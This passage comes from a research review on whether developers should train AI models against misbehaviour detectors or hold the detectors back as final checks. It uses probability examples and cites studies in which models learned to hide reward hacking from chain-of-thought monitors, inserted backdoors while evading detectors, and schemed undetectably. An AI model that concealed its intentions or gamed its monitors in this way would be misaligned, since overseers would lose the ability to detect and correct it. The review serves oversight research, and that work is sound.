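Developers can also keep a detector out of training and run it only on the finished model. They deploy the model if it passes, and otherwise discard it and train another. A detector used in training gives weaker evidence about the finished model, because the model may have learned the kinds of misbehaviour that the detector misses. Training against the detector can still be better if doing so prevents enough misbehaviour.

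### What a pass is worth

Suppose 30% of training runs would produce a model that misbehaves. A detector that was not used in training rejects 90% of those models (its TPR) and 5% of the honest ones (its FPR). Both rates are measured over whole models instead of single outputs. Out of 1,000 runs, 30 misbehaving models and 665 honest ones pass, so a model that passes misbehaves with probability 30/695, or 4.3%.

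Now suppose training against the detector cuts the share of runs that produce a misbehaving model to 10%, but the detector then catches only 20% of those models. Out of 1,000 runs, 80 misbehaving models and 855 honest ones pass, so 8.6% of the models that pass misbehave. That is twice the share without training against the detector, even though fewer models misbehave overall.

As when filtering a dataset, a pass multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR). Training made the odds before the test 3.9 times smaller and this factor 8 times larger. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* uses this form of Bayes' rule to argue that neither approach always wins. In the example, any one of these changes would make training against the detector the better choice:

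- Training cuts the share of bad runs to below about 5%, instead of 10%.
- The detector still catches more than 61% of bad models after training.
- The untouched detector catches less than 79% of bad models to begin with.

The chance that the deployed model misbehaves also depends on how many training runs the developer can do. The next table shows this chance, assuming the developer deploys the first model that passes, or the last one trained if none does.

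| Maximum number of runs | Detector kept for the final check | Detector also used in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 12% | 9% |
| 3 | 7% | 9% |
| No limit | 4% | 9% |

A developer who has to deploy the first model gains nothing from a final check. In this example, keeping the detector out of training is worthwhile only if the developer can discard two models.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) considers a more pessimistic case, in which only 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend. Aligned models pass a test 90% of the time and misaligned ones fail it 90% of the time, but a tiny change to a misaligned model is enough to make it pass. If developers penalise failure during training, MacDermott expects the chance of alignment to stay at about 10%.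 If they only test finished models and discard those that fail, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but MacDermott acknowledges that the 10% is a guess about what training does. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that a test may be hard to fake early in training, when the model is weak. Penalising failures then might change what the model values, whereas penalising them later might only teach it to pass the test.

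### Misbehaviour the detector cannot see

A developer may worry most about misbehaviour that no check will reveal. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* models this concern for scheming, in which a model deceptively pursues goals of its own. Let *a* be the share of runs that produce aligned models, *w* the share with scheming that the detector catches, and *s* the share with scheming that it misses. If training eliminates the detectable schemers, the other two groups have to fill the gap. The share of undetectable schemers falls only if training multiplies the ratio *a*/*s* by more than

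1 + *w*/*a*

In the earlier example, *a* is 70%, *w* is 27% and *s* is 3%, so the ratio has to improve by a factor of about 1.39. Instead, it fell from 23 to 11, because the share of undetected bad models rose from 3% to 8%. The condition also means that training against a detector is riskier when models fail it more often. If 60% of runs produced detectable schemers and 30% produced aligned models, the ratio would have to triple.

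### Retraining until a model passes

Discarding models that fail the check also selects for misbehaviour the detector misses, though less strongly than training does. In the example, undetected misbehaviour occurs in 3% of all runs but in 4.3% of the models that pass.

Those figures assume that each run is an independent draw. A commenter on *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* objects that successive runs usually differ in only a few settings and come from the same people's ideas. At the opposite extreme, 30% of training methods always produce misbehaving models and the other 70% never do. A model that passes on the first attempt then has a 4.3% chance of misbehaving. If the same method is repeated, the chance is 45% when the first model fails and the second passes, and 94% when the first two fail and the third passes. A developer who keeps repeating the same method until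 a model passes will deploy a misbehaving one 30% of the time, the same rate as without a detector.

A failure should therefore make developers doubt the training method as well as the model. If they change the method because of it, the detector has some influence over training, but much less than it would as a penalty. A final test produces one result per run, while a detector that scores 256 rollouts at each of 400 steps produces more than 100,000. MacDermott accepts that developers can overfit to a final test, but notes that in machine learning this is usually a much smaller problem than overfitting to the training objective.

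### Choosing a model by visible metrics

Developers also compare finished models, and this can go wrong if they reuse the detector from training. Ward and colleagues imagine a developer doing this with their number puzzles, where the detector recognised only one kind of hack. The developer scores each model by its training reward minus twice its rate of detected hacks. Among the models trained without gradient routing, the developer would deploy one trained with a penalty. That model hacks on 28% of rollouts, and the detector flags none of these hacks.

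This score favours undetected hacks because each one counts as a solved puzzle. A model that solves 60% of puzzles and hacks another 28% undetected would score 0.88, higher than the 0.79 of a better model that solves 79% without hacking.

A small independent check would expose the problem. If someone who can recognise every kind of hack read ten random rollouts from the model that hacks 28% of the time, they would have a 96% chance of finding at least one hack.

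### Training against written reasoning

Much of the debate over which detectors to reserve as checks concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A detector that reads it may find intentions that the answer doesn't reveal. Most of this debate refers to a result that Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2025. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), they trained a model on coding tasks against a detector that looked for reward hacking in its reasoning, and the model learned to hack without making this obvious in what it wrote.

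One objection is that the setup made concealment unusually easy, because Baker and colleagues deliberately showed the detector only the reasoning. The model could hide its intent there and still hack through its code edits. The same post describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert backdoors into code while evading detectors. Its reasoning helped it evade either a detector that read only the code or one that also read the reasoning, but not both at once. Several detectors with different weaknesses may therefore be harder to evade than any one of them.

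Baker and colleagues proposed keeping a model's reasoning readable by training only against detectors that have no access to it. Drori and colleagues (2026), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, found that this can also fail. A model that learns to produce harmless-looking answers may generalise to producing harmless-looking reasoning. Harmless-looking reasoning can also make a harmless-looking answer more likely, in which case training reinforces both.

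Even the KL penalty, which helped keep policies honest in earlier experiments, may have this side effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two runs in which models learned to hack. Only the model trained with a KL penalty gave reasoning that did not match its actions. With one run of each kind, the difference could be due to chance.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers generally avoid training reasoning to look good. OpenAI has a policy against scoring reasoning directly during reinforcement learning, but in May 2026 it disclosed that it had done so by accident for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear decline in how well detectors could read the models' reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

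Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines an error that accidentally graded the model's chain of thought in 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories. It explains that if the model had mentioned misaligned goals in one in a thousand of those trajectories, it could have learned to leave them out without changing its average score on tests of readability. Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Another Redwood post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, reports that one technical error affected both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A developer may therefore wrongly believe that a detector has not affected training.

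### Should any detector stay out of training?

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* collects several arguments for keeping some detectors out of training. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly selects for thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) would train only on final outputs, not on the reasoning behind them or the tools developers use to inspect it. John Wentworth objects even to penalising bad outputs, because this also rewards bad behaviour that looks good.

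*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026) argues that training against interpretability tools deserves study. All alignment training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow this for outputs but forbid it for activations. Activations might also show whether a model did the right thing for the right reason, which is hard to specify using outputs alone. Nanda is unsure whether using these methods on the most advanced models would help overall.

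Bronson Schoen replied that having a detector in reserve is what matters. If developers train against outputs, they can still check the reasoning, and if they train against the reasoning, they can still check the activations. If they train against the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they may have no way left to check whether the model has merely hidden it. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment.

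Nanda answered that interpretability includes more than one tool, so a more complex probe might still work if a simple one stops working, and that nobody has yet shown these tools are dependable enough for a final check. Nanda also said that the effect of training against a probe depends on whether the probe stays fixed. If it does, developers can probably train a new one afterwards that works. If they retrain it every 100 steps, the policy may learn activations that no probe can read easily, although retraining would probably also make the penalty more effective.

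*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes training against some detectors and reserving others. Suppose developers in the earlier example train against one detector, which cuts the share of bad runs to 10%, and reserve another with the same original error rates. If training leaves the second detector's accuracy unchanged, a model that passes it has a 1.2% chance of misbehaving. If the second detector's TPR falls to 50%, that chance is 5.5%, which is worse than the 4.3% from reserving a single detector and training against none.

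A detector reserved for checking is useful only if its mistakes differ from those of the detector used in training. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, policies trained against a judge learned tricks that might fool other judges too. One such trick was to explain the code after a hack, which happened in 5% of hacks without a judge and 29% with one. A second language model with a similar prompt may therefore be a poor choice for the reserved detector.

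Whether to train against a detector also depends on the kind of misbehaviour. One commenter on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* would keep detectors as far from training as possible, partly because companies have an incentive to declare success once the obvious detector finds nothing. A reply argues that training is reasonable for frequent failures that each do little harm, since developers learn little from seeing them again. Reward hacking often fits that description better than scheming does.

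### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting, which requests or permits the bad behaviour during training but not after deployment, can reduce misbehaviour without using a detector during training. Ward and colleagues tried seven such prompts on their number puzzles, including one that told the model its only objective was to make the test pass by any means. They used a detector to help identify promising prompts before training, but not afterwards. Even the best prompt reduced hacking on the puzzles without eliminating it, and the model solved fewer puzzles than with gradient routing. The next table shows how the trained models behaved on two other sets of coding problems with editable tests.

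| Training on the puzzles | Hacking on HumanEval | Hacking on LeetCode | HumanEval problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1% | 12% | 60.5% |
| No intervention | 29% | 63% | 44.6% |
| Penalty on flagged answers | 7% | 39% | 70.7% |
| Inoculation prompting | 6% | 25% | 61.1% |
| Gradient routing | 1% | 10% | 68.9% |

Inoculation prompting prevented more than half of the hacking that training would otherwise have taught, but unlike gradient routing, it did not return hacking to its original level. The comparison may be slightly unfair, because Ward and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for the penalty and gradient routing but not for inoculation prompting. Its results also varied across three runs.

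The effect of prompting was even less consistent in the earlier coding study that used the `run_tests()` exploit. In some runs the model seldom hacked without the prompt, while in others it learned the exploit almost completely. The prompt that protected best explicitly named the loophole, which a developer can do only if they already know about it. That prompt also reduced coding performance the most.

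Even a partial reduction in misbehaviour could be useful, because the policy isn't rewarded for evading a detector kept out of training. If inoculation prompting cut the share of bad runs in the first example from 30% to 15%, and the detector stayed as accurate on the remaining misbehaviour, a model that passed would have a 1.8% chance of misbehaving.
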